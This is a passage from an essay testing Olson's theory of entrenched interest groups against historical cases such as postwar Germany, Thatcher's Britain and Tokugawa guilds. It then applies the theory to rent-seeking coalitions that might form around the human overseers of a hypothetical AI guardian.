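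Trade unions changed more. Germany had eight national federations in 1933 and four in 1950, and the largest federation's share of union members rose from 67 to 92 percent. Austria went from three federations to one. Unger and van Waarden suggest that the new German unions could be so broad because the Nazis had destroyed the old, divided ones.

This half supports Olson. In Resources he counted West Germany among the countries with encompassing organizations, and a broader union has more reason for restraint by the sL test. But his theory doesn't explain why such organizations appeared within a few years, since large groups should take longest to organize. Governments and occupying armies appear to have organized them.

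Union federations didn't stay broad everywhere. Between 1945 and 1985 the largest federation's share of union members fell from 95 to 70 percent in Denmark, from 82 to 60 percent in Sweden and from 93 to 32 percent in France. Unions split along political or religious lines, or white-collar workers set up their own federations. If peace tends to make organizations narrower again, that would support Olson's argument better than the number of organizations does.

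### Whether a surviving group keeps its power

The end of communism in Hungary is a useful second test because it was a sharp break in both politics and the economy. Researchers followed interest groups in health care, higher education and energy policy. By 2019, on average 6.3 percent of the groups from before the transition had dissolved, compared with 27.8 percent of those founded since 1990.

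The later groups had less time to fail, so the gap is even wider than it looks. If the later groups formed at a steady rate, about 2.4 percent of them closed each year, compared with about 0.2 percent of the older ones. That fits Olson's belief that established groups hardly ever die, but it counts against his belief that upheaval kills them.

The comparison favors the older groups because they had already survived their early years, when organizations fail most often, and because any that collapsed before the records begin in 1989 are missing. A fairer test would compare them with equally old groups in a country that had no revolution. Still, if the revolution had removed coalitions, it should have closed more than one in sixteen of the older groups.

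An organization can outlive its power, though. *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth* (Mokyr and Nye, 2007) describes how acts of Parliament in 1813 and 1833 ended the East India Company's monopoly on British trade with Asia. The Company carried on until after the Indian rebellion of 1857, so a count of organizations in 1834 would not have shown that it had lost its monopoly.

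A group's power can also outlive its organization, or grow under a new one. Germany's national organization of small craft firms has its roots in the medieval guilds, but the Nazis strengthened it in 1933 by giving it its comprehensive form. It survived the liberal reforms after the war and continued under democracy.

Some evidence from Hungary suggests that influence survived along with the organizations. Gallai and colleagues (2015) surveyed interest groups there and found that those founded under communism had better relations with the government than either older or younger groups. But good relations don't necessarily bring privileges. A doctors' association may see the minister every month because the minister needs its advice, and still fail to keep out foreign doctors.

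Olson's prediction covers coalitions that an upheaval has weakened as well as those it has abolished, so counting the survivors can neither refute nor confirm it. To find out whether a war removed a coalition, we would need to know whether people who had been kept out of its trade could enter it afterwards, and what happened to its prices. The figures above don't measure either, but they do make it hard to believe that defeat and revolution generally leave a society without organized groups.

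Japan may be Olson's best case, since it has the lowest share of old associations, 19 percent, and is not among the countries that Unger and van Waarden studied. The American-led occupation broke up the zaibatsu, the family-controlled conglomerates that had dominated Japanese industry. But many of their companies later regrouped, so even in Japan the break was less complete than that figure suggests.

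### Britain under Thatcher

Margaret Thatcher's government, in office in Britain from 1979 to 1990, took on some of the groups Olson had in mind. It sold state-owned companies and opened markets, and laws passed between 1980 and 1990 ended the closed shop, which in Olson's terms was one of the unions' most important selective incentives.

Nobody had invaded Britain, and there was no revolution. Rosser concludes that Britain, Olson's central example, undercut Olson's argument that a stable democracy must stagnate. Olson mostly avoided the subject in his later work, but he had never ruled out peaceful reform. According to the obituary on LittleSis, he thought a nation could defeat its narrow interests, but only if people recognized the danger.

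In Unger and van Waarden's figures, British growth rose from 0.6 percent a year in 1973–81 to 2.1 percent in 1981–94, while the average for 14 rich countries hardly moved. The reforms may not account for the whole 1.5-point rise. Swiss growth rose from 0.5 to 1.7 percent over the same periods without a government like Thatcher's, and 1981 was a recession year in Britain, which makes growth in the following years look stronger. Kenworthy's comparison, which counted her government as a disruption, points the same way.

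This is good evidence that an elected government can weaken powerful groups, but much weaker evidence about what the economy gains when it does. We also can't generalize much from it to other groups. Unions lost a great deal of power, but a government has less reason to attack groups whose votes or money it depends on. Selling a state monopoly can even create a new coalition if the buyers keep the monopoly.

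McLean complains that careless readers in the 1980s took Olson for a Thatcherite. Olson believed that some governments do some things well, and breaking up a coalition may require a stronger government, as it did in 18th-century Britain.

### How Parliament overrode local privileges

Britain before the Industrial Revolution was full of small monopolies. Most people traded within a few miles of home, and bad roads and local rules protected each town's producers from the next town's. Olson thought the civil wars and the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, when Parliament replaced one king with another and became the supreme power, had weakened these groups by creating a strong national government. Mokyr and Nye accept much of this, but ask how a country run by landowners abolished so many privileges over the following 150 years without another upheaval.

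Cheaper transport also ended some coalitions' control over prices. Suppose a town's potters agree to charge $100 for goods that cost them $70 to make. An outside potter with the same costs who pays $40 for carriage can't undercut them. If a new canal cuts the carriage to $10, he can sell at $80 and the agreement fails, though the potters' association may go on meeting for years.

In the English cloth industry, well-organized workers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire resisted new machinery, while Yorkshire adopted it. Once the two regions sold in the same market, the western producers had to accept the machines or lose their trade. The workers' local success did not help them, because the industry declined where resistance was strong, according to Mokyr (1992) in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*.

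Integration could itself be blocked. From 1699 to 1720, members of Parliament from Cheshire held up a scheme to make the River Weaver navigable. Somebody had to be able to overrule such opponents, and Parliament could. Mokyr and Nye call it a "meta-institution", an institution that sets the rules by which other institutions change. It could authorize a canal, rearrange land ownership or repeal a trade's privileges, and even the losers generally accepted its right to do so. Parliament passed about 20 acts a year before the Glorious Revolution and 209 a year in 1760–1800.

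At first this made Parliament a better place to seek favors. More than 70 percent of acts between 1660 and 1800 concerned a single place or project, and the rich used them for their own benefit. Parliament later withdrew some favors. In 1830, for example, it reversed a licensing policy that since 1729 had discouraged new brewers and favored a few large ones, which were easy to tax. It could do so because the decision now belonged to a central government, which didn't have to worry about local magistrates and brewers.

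Parliament removed many other privileges too. In 1774 it repealed a 1721 act that had protected wool and silk makers from competition. In 1814 it repealed a 250-year-old law restricting who could practice a trade, in 1846 the tariffs on imported grain, and in 1849 most of the remaining shipping restrictions. It also refused a 1776 request from wool workers to suppress the spinning jenny.

Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, has a simple way to describe what was at stake in such petitions. A society decides whether to adopt a new technology by some mixture of three methods:

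G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V.

G_M is the decision the market would reach, G_D that of an authorized body such as a parliament or court, and G_V that of a popular vote. We can read α and β as the shares of cases that go to the market and to the authorized body. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, 60 inventions in 100 need only willing buyers, 30 need official approval and 10 need to win a vote. People who expect to lose in the market try to move the decision elsewhere. In 1809 Parliament repealed a 1551 law against gig mills, machines used to finish woolen cloth, which returned that decision to the market. A larger α isn't always better, as Mokyr admits, because a market may fail to adopt a technology that needs several firms to act together.

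#### Why the elite went along

The landowners who controlled Parliament had a lot to lose in the long run, but in the short run they did very well. Coal, canals and growing towns raised the value of their land. Government income grew nearly five times as fast as the economy over the 18th century, but revenue from the land tax hardly changed because the government taxed what the middle classes consumed. By a rough estimate, 179 of the 189 millionaires who died between 1809 and 1859 had their wealth in land.

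Mokyr and Nye also argue that ideas mattered. Adam Smith and other writers persuaded a growing number of politicians that trade could benefit both sides, which made privileges harder to defend as in the national interest. The influence of these ideas is difficult to prove, since the same politicians often stood to gain from abolishing privileges. But it helps to explain why Parliament abolished them when it could have gone on selling them.

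Parliamentary procedure also mattered. From 1844 the House of Commons staffed its committees on railway bills only with members who had no stake in them, and in 1855 it extended the rule to all private bills. Each member had to declare that he had no personal interest in the bill and that his constituents had no local interest in it. Since members could no longer use these committees to deliver local favors, there was little point in lobbying them to do so.

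Workers had no vote during this process, and Parliament answered their resistance with harsh laws against organizing. Small farmers lost land when common fields became private property. Living standards for workers improved little before 1850. Some of the people Parliament overrode were defending their living and had no other way to do so. The grain tariffs, which protected landowners, were among the last protections Parliament removed.

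#### Shocks neither necessary nor sufficient

Mokyr and Nye conclude that shocks were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful change. They agree that France and the Netherlands fit Olson's account, because revolution and conquest there destroyed guilds and internal trade barriers. Britain achieved a similar result through legislation.

The second half of the claim seems right. The wars with France from 1793 to 1815 were a great shock, and they set back a movement towards freer trade that had begun in the 1780s. The first half needs a qualification, because Parliament owed its supremacy to the upheavals of the 17th century, and Olson could reply that a shock created the body that did the reforming. Still, the repeals came between 85 and 160 years later. If an institution founded by one upheaval can still be removing privileges that long afterwards, a society doesn't need a new war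 each time its coalitions become troublesome.

Britain always faced outside pressure, though. When a parliamentary committee defended wool machinery in 1806, it pointed out that the country was "surrounded by powerful and civilized Nations" that were building up their own manufactures. Without such neighbors, Parliament might have been more sympathetic to the wool workers.

### Cardwell's Law

Mokyr had already built a general theory on that kind of pressure. The historian Donald Cardwell had observed that no society stays technologically creative for long. Mokyr named this Cardwell's Law and explained it for general readers in *Creative Forces* (Reason, 1993). He argues that people threatened by new technology eventually block it through laws, regulations and sometimes violence. The Dutch led in technology in the 17th century and the British in the early 19th, and both later lost that lead.

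The world as a whole kept advancing because another country took the lead each time. Mokyr compares this to a relay race. Rivalry between countries also limits resistance to invention within each one. A ruler who suppresses an invention risks a neighbor adopting it, and badly treated inventors can leave. Peter the Great, for example, gave technically creative people more freedom because he thought Russia's survival depended on it.

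In *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, Mokyr (1994) simulated the idea on a computer, with chance affecting the outcome of each political struggle over an innovation. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in an "absorbing" state of stagnation, which it can never leave. With several competing economies, Cardwell's law no longer holds for the world as a whole, even if it holds for each economy.

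A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a creative society has a 50 percent chance of stagnating in any century and can't recover by itself. The chance that it is still creative after ten centuries is about 1 in 1,000. With ten such societies that have no effect on one another, the chance that at least one is still creative is only about 1 percent. Now suppose pressure from a creative rival gives each stagnant society a 50 percent chance of recovering in any century. Progress then stops only if all ten are stagnant at once, and the chance of that happening within ten centuries is about 1 percent. If the ten shared one set of laws and always stagnated together, they would count as one society.

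The law is harder to assess as a historical claim. It sets no date by which a leader must fail, so a country that is still creative is never a counterexample. Mokyr wrote in 1993 that many people thought the United States was about to succumb to it, but American companies went on to dominate software and the internet. Countries can also lose the lead because others catch up, without becoming any less inventive.

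Rivalry doesn't always defeat resistance either, though it seems to make obstruction harder. Mokyr argues that resistance in Britain grew after 1850, when its rivals were getting stronger. Unions found ways to obstruct new machines, and the government did little to help innovators. Free trade limited the damage, because British producers couldn't stop foreigners from using better methods and selling their goods in Britain. In Germany, blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors joined forces against the automobile, and by 1914 Germany had far fewer cars than Britain or France.

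Competition between states can also end in war, as Mokyr recognized. He thought too little competition could lead to stagnation and too much to catastrophe, and pointed to the inventive decades before 1914 as an example of both the benefit and the danger. His strongest claim, published in *Reason*, is that even a benevolent world government would eventually end progress, because unified laws and institutions would leave nobody to continue it when resistance won. Peace alone would not have this effect, because states that never fought but kept different laws could still compete for inventors and customers.

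### Mechanisms and their requirements

War is the only mechanism in the table that a guardian would rule out by definition. In Britain, several of the others worked together against coalitions: Parliament's authority, a national market and foreign rivals.

| Mechanism | Example | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat, occupation or revolution | Germany and Japan after 1945 | A new regime that abolishes privileges as well as organizations, then a stable legal order | Members revive old groups, or the new regime creates its own |
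| Merger into broader organizations | German and Austrian unions after 1945 | A government or employers who want a single partner to negotiate with | Narrow groups persist inside, or split off later |
| Reform by an elected government | Britain under Thatcher | Voters who see the problem and a majority that doesn't depend on the groups | The government spares its own supporters, or a later one restores the privileges |
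| A higher authority that overrides local privileges | Parliament, 1689–1849 | Legitimacy with the losers, and decision-makers with no stake in the outcome | Groups move their lobbying to the higher authority |
| Market integration | Woolen cloth in England | Cheap transport, no internal barriers and producers outside the group's control | The group wins protection for the whole market |
| Sharing the gains with those who could block change | British landowners | Gains large enough to share, and a promise the powerful can trust | People without influence pay the bill |
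| Rivalry between states | Britain and its European competitors | Several independent states, and people and ideas that can move between them | Rulers close their borders, or the rivalry ends in war |

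## Coalitions under long unchallenged rule

A guardian would rule out war and revolution, so a useful comparison is a country that had neither for a long time. Japan had more than two centuries of internal peace under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who held power until 1868. If stability makes coalitions accumulate, they should have accumulated in Japan during this period.

### Guilds before and during the peace

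Japan had guilds long before the Tokugawa came to power. Each paid a patron, such as a temple or a nobleman, for tax exemptions and a protected place in a market. *Brotherhoods and Stock Societies* (2008), a history of Japanese guilds, puts their number at a few dozen in 1200 and several thousand by the civil wars of the 16th century. They multiplied as central authority broke down, because every rival for power wanted guilds to sponsor. The warlords who reunited the country then abolished most of them, partly to cut off their rivals' income.

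The abolition fits Olson's view that upheaval removes coalitions. The earlier growth doesn't fit his second implication, because it peaked during civil war. A divided country may have more people with privileges to sell.

During the peace, a new kind of guild called the *kabunakama* appeared, and the government founded many of the early ones. It set up a pawnbrokers' guild in Edo, now Tokyo, in 1642 to control interest rates, and guilds of used-goods dealers in 1645 to keep stolen goods out of the shops. In 1657 it banned merchants from forming unregulated guilds, but by 1721 it was ordering many trades to organize. One guild of ten Edo wholesalers, formed around 1700 in response to losses from piracy, grew to 65 groups by the 19th century.

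So organized groups did become more common during the peace. But Olson expected groups to form slowly because of free riding, and here the government removed that obstacle. Sake brewers could not legally brew unless they belonged to the guild, which gave them a very strong selective incentive to join.

### What the guilds and the government gained

A *kabu*, or share, gave a merchant the right to run one shop or workshop in a particular trade and area. The owner could lease the share, pawn it or leave it to an heir. He could sell it only with the other guild members' approval, according to *The Role of the Merchant Coalition in Premodern Japanese Economic Development* (Okazaki, 2001). Where a guild limited the number of shares, its members had a legal monopoly.

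In return, the government received taxes and help with running the economy. Guilds policed their members and had to hold prices down. Sake licenses stated how much rice each brewer could use, which helped the government manage the price of rice, its main source of tax income. The guilds had little direct political influence, though merchants had some hold over the ruling class because they lent it money. *Debt, Merchants, and the State in Early Modern Japan* argues that by acting together against defaulters, merchants could make samurai, the hereditary warriors, repay their debts.

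Guilds could not always enforce a legal monopoly. In 1755 the soy sauce brewers of Kyoto formed a guild with 176 members, and a month later they won the right to exclude brewers from elsewhere. They never managed to enforce it. Outside brewers kept selling directly to shops, and their regional lords pressed Kyoto to let them. By the early 19th century the outsiders dominated the Kyoto market with better soy sauce at lower prices. Japan was at peace, but some rivalry between governments remained because the country had about 260 semi-autonomous domains.

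### How a guild could enforce contracts

Tokugawa courts gave lenders little protection. Between 1661 and 1843 the government announced ten times that the courts in Edo would not hear suits over loans that carried interest or had no collateral. Yet merchants traded heavily on credit. Okazaki attributes this to guilds, which enforced contracts in place of the courts. The salt wholesalers' code of 1741, for example, required all members to stop trading with any broker who cheated one of them on price.

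Suppose a broker earns $200 a year from each of 30 merchants and could gain $1,000 by cheating one of them. The lost business would outweigh the gain after five years if only the victim stopped trading with him, but after two months if all 30 did.

Guilds used the same method in manufacturing. Silk weavers in the town of Kiryu supplied yarn to subcontractors, who could steal some of it. The weavers' code of 1824 barred members from giving yarn or looms to a subcontractor who had cheated another member, and from hiring workers who had cheated. That would deter theft, but a blacklist also gives employers a great deal of power over anyone they accuse.

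A boycott works only if members hear about the cheating, so guilds circulated letters and kept registers of offenders. The cheater must also have few other people to trade with, and Okazaki points out that the guilds' monopolies ensured this. The same monopolies let members overcharge customers, so a government could hardly stop the overcharging without somewhat weakening contract enforcement.

### The ban and its reversal

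In 1841 the government was short of money. The price of rice had stagnated while other prices rose, and officials blamed the guilds. They banned the guilds in 1841–42 as part of a wider program called the Tenpo Reform.

*Brotherhoods and Stock Societies* reports inflation and confusion in the markets, whereas prices should have fallen if monopoly had been keeping them high. In 1848 a senior Edo official wrote that prices had not come down and that credit had become hard to get. In Kyoto, the official in charge of silk weaving complained that newcomers were selling shoddy cloth and damaging the district's reputation. Established weavers had an obvious interest in that complaint, but the Edo official had less reason to defend the guilds.

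Okazaki compared the nine years before the ban with the nine years after it:

| Measure | 1833–41 | 1842–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth of the real money supply | +0.57% | −2.29% |
| Correlation between general prices in Edo and Osaka | 0.961 | 0.788 |
| Average correlation between rice prices in 13 regions | 0.824 | 0.487 |

Okazaki uses the real money supply, which is the amount of money adjusted for prices, as a rough guide to economic activity. It fell even though the earlier period included two years of severe famine and the later period had none. The correlations measure how closely prices in different places moved together, and they should be high if merchants can buy where goods are cheap and sell where they are expensive. For rice, the correlation fell in 70 of the 78 pairs of regions.

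The famine complicates the price evidence, because a nationwide shortage pushes prices up everywhere at once. Suppose rice prices vary partly for national reasons and partly for local ones. The correlation between two towns is then

N / (N + L),

where N is the variance due to national causes and L the variance due to local ones. If N is four times L, the correlation is 0.8. If the famine ends and N falls to the same size as L, the correlation drops to 0.5, although the towns trade exactly as before. That is about the size of the fall in the table.

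The price gap between regions at a given time is a better measure, because a nationwide famine wouldn't necessarily widen it. Okazaki cites a study by the historian Matao Miyamoto that found these gaps grew after the 1830s. This supports Okazaki's account but ties the change less closely to 1842.

Other policies changed too. In 1843 the government again told the Edo courts to refuse loan suits, which alone would have made credit scarcer. The reform also restricted luxury spending, so a sharp fall in sales at a large Edo kimono shop in 1842 is weak evidence about the guilds.

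Overall, the evidence suggests that the ban did more harm than good in its first decade. This counts against the idea that a government can speed up an economy just by abolishing its coalitions. It is weaker evidence against Olson, who predicted fast growth only under a stable legal order, which merchants did not have if the courts refused to hear their loan suits. Both views of the guilds could be right, because the ban ended both their monopolies and their enforcement of contracts.

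The government restored the guilds in 1851, but it stopped collecting dues from them and required them to admit newcomers unless they had an obvious reason not to. This looks like an attempt to keep the guilds' enforcement while ending their monopoly. It is hard to tell whether this could have worked, because American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and the regime fell in 1868.

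### How far Japan resembles a guarded society

Tokugawa Japan's economy may have begun to grow after almost two centuries of Tokugawa rule, when a simple version of Olson's theory would predict a slowdown. Estimates by Shigeo Akashi that Okazaki uses show no upward trend in the real money supply from 1725 to 1790, then slow growth of about 0.7 percent a year until 1856, or about 58 percent in total. If the money supply tracked the economy, growth began soon after the government had promoted guilds most actively, though the timing doesn't prove that guilds caused it.

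The Tokugawa were also human rulers with their own interests. They needed revenue, and they appear to have misjudged what the guilds did. They belonged to the samurai class, which made up around 8 percent of the population in 1650 and lived largely on taxes from peasants. The samurai may have been a costlier coalition than any merchant guild, but the 1841 guild ban left their privileges intact.

Their rule was also eventually challenged. Japan limited its contact with foreign powers for two centuries but could not stop them from developing better ships and guns. Under the guardian premises, no outside rival would ever expose a society's weaknesses this way.

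### Do states become fragile with age?

The Tokugawa regime lasted about 265 years. Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia lasted at most around 300 years, according to a co-author of a study described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). That study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), examined whether premodern states in general became more likely to end as they aged.

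The main sample contains 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database of 291 political units gave similar results. Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death at different ages. If 200 states reach age 50 and two end within the next year, the risk at that age is 1 percent.

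The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years. The pattern in states remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes, according to Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that a state's form of government made very little difference.

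Another study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), found no sign that empires become more likely to collapse as they age. It examined 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. If the risk of collapse were the same at every age, about one in 300 each year, half of them should have ended within 207 years. Half actually ended within 210 years, and the rest of the distribution also fitted a constant risk. Ciliberti acknowledges that a good fit doesn't prove the risk was constant. The two studies also count different things. For example, Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

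The way researchers choose states could also make young ones look safer than they were. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the main database used by Scheffer and colleagues included only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This leaves out states that fell apart when their founder died. Their exclusion is less likely to explain a rise in risk that continued for two centuries.

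#### What the leveling off means

The leveling off doesn't show that states stop becoming more fragile, because old states may be the ones that were sturdy from the start. Similarly, a wall that has withstood 200 cannonballs is probably sturdier than one that has withstood two (Noahpinion 2014).

Suppose 50 states each have a 1 percent risk of ending every year and another 50 have a risk of 0.2 percent, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 0.6 percent. After 200 years about seven of the fragile states and 33 of the sturdy ones remain, and the average risk has fallen to about 0.33 percent. If every state were also becoming more fragile, that could offset the fall and leave the average flat. So we can't tell from the data whether a single society that lasted for millennia would keep getting weaker.

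#### Why age doesn't point to interest groups

Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes of aging. Extractive institutions come closest to Olson's theory, but the study didn't measure coalitions. Kemp's database doesn't record why each state ended, and an "end" can mean anything from a new ruling family to the collapse of a whole society. Olson's theory is also mainly about slow growth, and a stagnant state can survive for a long time if nobody attacks it.

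Other mechanisms can produce similar lifespans. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which growing populations produce more members of the elite than there are positions for them. States that formed after an earlier crisis lasted about 200 years before this surplus of elites caused a collapse, unless a rival annexed them first. Only 30 percent of states in the simulation collapsed from within, but all the largest empires did, because few rivals were big enough to invade them.

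Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, blame administration. In their model, an empire's territory grows each year at the rate

r × (1 − e^(αt)),

where t is the number of years since its peak, r sets the pace of expansion, and α is the rate at which the burden of running the empire grows. Before the peak t is negative, so the empire expands, and afterwards it shrinks. The curve fits 14 empires well, and Britain's overseas Colonial Service did grow at roughly the predicted rate, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. But any burden that grows exponentially would fit equally well, including the cost of interest groups. The curve also fits Nazi Germany, which lost its territory because the Allied armies took it.

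#### Fragility without shocks

A state's risk of ending depends on how often shocks occur and how likely each one is to end it. If a serious shock has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, and aging raises the chance that it is fatal from 10 to 40 percent, the yearly risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent. A guardian that prevented every such shock would reduce the risk to zero, whatever the state's age. The state could still become four times as fragile, but its survival record would not show this.

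*Will World Government Rot?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites the survival study as evidence that old political systems decay. Hanson asks whether a world government would also decay, as large software systems and legal codes tend to, or keep renewing itself, as competitive industries do. The survival study can't settle this, because the states in it had neighbors that could conquer or replace them.

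## Which coalitions could form around the oversight of a guardian

One of Hanson's worries about world government doesn't depend on how long ancient states lasted. He argues on Overcoming Bias that as the threat of outside competition weakens, large-scale politics becomes freer to focus on internal conflict and rent seeking. A rent is income or advantage beyond what someone needs to keep supplying a service, usually protected by a rule or barrier. A guardian without rivals would remove outside competition altogether.

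Together with Olson's theory, this suggests an argument with five premises:

1. Decisions about overseeing the guardian benefit some people more than others.
2. The people who gain are few and organized, while the people who lose are many and unorganized.
3. Groups persist once they have formed.
4. The guardian protects the political and legal order in which these groups operate.
5. Nothing else removes them.

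If all five premises are true, groups that profit from oversight would form and keep their gains for as long as the guardian lasted. The last three premises matter only if such groups form, which depends on the first two.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho asks "who controls those who control the AI" and warns that an AI oligarchy might not be much better than losing control of AI. In Carvalho's scenario, the elite gets its power from a few dominant AI companies. A guardian's overseers could gain power without owning anything if they made decisions that other people cared about.

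### How much the overseers can decide

Suppose the mandate never changes and the guardian applies it without asking anyone. Human auditors can publish reports, but these don't affect what the guardian does, so a group that won over every auditor would still gain nothing from the guardian.

Olson's condition for one member to pay alone can include this. If a campaign raises the chance of a favorable decision by p, a member profits from paying for all of it when

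p × F × V > C.

In the earlier example, each of the 10 firms stood to gain $100,000 from a $50,000 campaign. For one firm to profit on average from paying for the campaign alone, the campaign would have to raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. If humans have no discretion, lobbying can't raise that chance at all, so it isn't worthwhile however large the gain would be.

Most other designs leave something to win:

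| What the overseers can do | What a group could win |
|---|---|
| Publish reports only | Fees, if somebody has to pay for the reports |
| Interpret unclear terms | A favorable reading, until later overseers change it |
| License the people who do oversight work | Jobs with few competitors |
| Grant exceptions | A privilege that others lack |
| Amend the mandate | A lasting change in everyone's rights |
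| Appoint their own successors | Influence over all of these for generations |

Removing one of these powers may only lead coalitions to compete over another. For example, overseers who can't grant an exception for a dangerous technology could still decide that it doesn't count as dangerous.

The power to appoint successors can make a temporary advantage last. Suppose a faction has a majority on the oversight council, and an outside body replaces the whole council every 20 years. If each new council has an even chance of favoring the faction, the chance that it keeps its majority through ten replacements is about 1 in 1,000. If the council chooses its own successors and the faction has a 5 percent chance of losing control at each replacement, the chance is about 60 percent.

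A fixed mandate avoids this, but people still have to write it, and they have more reason to fight over the text if it is permanent. Suppose a clause brings a group $1 million a year, and the group discounts future money by 2 percent a year. The clause is worth about $9 million to the group if it lasts ten years and $50 million if it lasts forever. But the group would have to guess what will be valuable centuries later. Someone writing permanent privileges in 1700 might have secured the whale fisheries without ever thinking of radio frequencies.

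So the first premise is close to false for a guardian with a fixed mandate, at least once the mandate is in force, but it is very likely true if the overseers can grant exceptions or amend the mandate, because few such decisions would affect everyone equally.

### What would still be scarce

If the guardian made food, housing and medicine abundant, people might have much less reason to fight over money. Carvalho considers a superabundant world possible. But some things stay scarce however much a society produces. A council of nine has only nine seats, a stretch of coast has room for only so many houses, and only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth by status. Economists call things "positional goods" when their value depends on other people not having them.

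Access to the overseers would also be scarce. If 1,000 overseers each heard one petition an hour for 2,000 hours a year, they would hear 2 million petitions a year, and each of 10 billion people would get a turn once every 5,000 years. Anyone who could get a hearing sooner would have a large advantage, and the staff who decided the order of the petitions would have considerable power. An AI could summarize all 10 billion petitions, but somebody would still have to choose which ones the overseers acted on.

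Authority over rules is probably the most valuable of these scarce things, because whoever has it can influence who gets offices, land and hearings.

It is hard to know how much people would still care about political office and well-placed houses. The very rich compete for both today, which suggests that having plenty doesn't end competition for them. But the very rich grew up in a world where money could run out, and people who had never lived in such a world might be less competitive.

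### A dollar a year from 10 billion people

Suppose the overseers rule that only licensed auditors may inspect the guardian's records. The rule costs each of 10 billion people $1 a year, or $10 billion in total. Half of this gives each of 200,000 auditors $25,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere. The other half pays for unnecessary paperwork and duplicate inspections.

An auditor also pays the $1, and so comes out $24,999 ahead. By the sL test, the auditors bear almost none of the $5 billion waste. A person who would save $1 a year from repeal has no reason to spend even an hour working for it.

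This argument for the second premise has a gap. A group of 200,000 is small compared with 10 billion but still far too large to escape free riding. By Olson's condition, an auditor would pay alone only for a campaign that cost less than $25,000, and defending the rule might cost $100 million a year.

Licensing could solve the auditors' problem of organizing. If auditors must belong to a professional body to keep their licenses, the body can raise the $100 million by charging each of them $500 a year, which is only 2 percent of what the rule is worth to them. A few large firms could also solve the problem. A firm that employed a fifth of the auditors and kept half of their extra income would make $500 million a year from the rule, so it could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $400 million. Without compulsory dues, large firms or something similar, the auditors might be as disorganized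 as everyone else.

Auditors also need to limit their numbers. If anyone who passed a fair exam could become an auditor, people would keep joining until the extra income disappeared. With 400,000 auditors sharing the same $5 billion, each would get $12,500. So an auditors' coalition would have more reason to fight over the number of licenses than over whether audits should exist.

The audits could be well worth having even if the auditors earn rents. If the audits prevented mistakes that would cost each person an average of $3 a year, people would be $2 better off with the rule than without it. Open entry would add up to 50 cents to that gain. A person could therefore have good reasons to support the audits and still object to the limit on licenses.

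In a very rich society, $25,000 might matter little to anyone. The auditors might then care more about the status of a license that only 200,000 people could hold.

### Interpreters, appointing bodies and holders of exemptions

**Interpreters** would be the lawyers, judges and scholars who argue about what the mandate means. They would gain if it became complicated, which could happen without their planning it. Each new ruling might conflict with any earlier one. A hundred rulings make 4,950 pairs to check and 1,000 make 499,500, so ten times as many rulings create about a hundred times as much potential work.

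Hanson notes that rulers have sometimes simplified legal systems, as when the emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured. Justinian had authority over the lawyers, whereas interpreters with the final say over a guardian's mandate would have to eliminate their own work to simplify it. But a superintelligence could easily check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 rules, so people would need human interpreters only if the rules gave human readings some special authority.

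**Appointing bodies** might be governments, courts or universities that each name some of the overseers. Suppose 20 bodies name one overseer each. All 20 would lose influence if a new country or profession got a seat, so they would share a reason to oppose adding one. Free riding would be a much smaller obstacle for them than for 200,000 auditors, because they are few enough to notice if one of them stops cooperating and they already have staff and budgets.

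**Holders of exemptions** may fit the second premise best. Suppose the mandate bans building along a coastline, but the overseers exempt 500 households that already live there. If each exemption is worth $2 million, the households together have $1 billion at stake. Part of that value comes from the lack of neighbors, so they would oppose extending the exemption to 5,000 more households as well as ending it. Everyone else loses a small chance to live by the sea, and hardly anyone would campaign over that.

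Some exemption holders would not be protecting a rent. A religious community might have an exemption because the mandate would otherwise forbid its way of life. If it would be glad for others to have the same freedom, it isn't protecting a rent as the coastal households are.

These groups might not work together. Auditors might want frequent inspections of the exempt households, and the households would want none. Interpreters could earn a living from the dispute. But the groups might also trade favors, each supporting the others' privileges at the expense of people who had none.

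#### Could the losers organize?

Cheap AI assistants could weaken the second premise. An assistant could read every proposed rule and tell people which ones would cost them money, so staying informed would take almost no effort.

Knowing about a rule doesn't remove the temptation to let others fight it. An assistant could offer a pledge that takes effect only if enough other people sign, so that nobody wastes money on a campaign that never starts, but each person could still hope that the pledge succeeds without them. In a population of 10 billion, though, if just 1 percent gave $1 each out of conviction, they would raise $100 million, as much as the auditors in the example. Oliver makes this point about large social movements, and it becomes stronger when joining takes only a few seconds.

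The losers might also have less leverage as workers. Carvalho argues that throughout history the owners of capital have depended on workers, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence, along with much of the incentive to share. If machines did most of the work under a guardian, a strike would put little pressure on the overseers. Ordinary people would then have to rely on votes, courts and persuasion, and whether these were enough would depend on how the oversight worked.

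### Present-day interests around AI oversight

There is no guardian to oversee today, since current AI companies have rivals and governments can overrule them. But legislators are already deciding who may test AI systems and who must submit to testing, and we can see which groups take part.

#### Lobbying and elections

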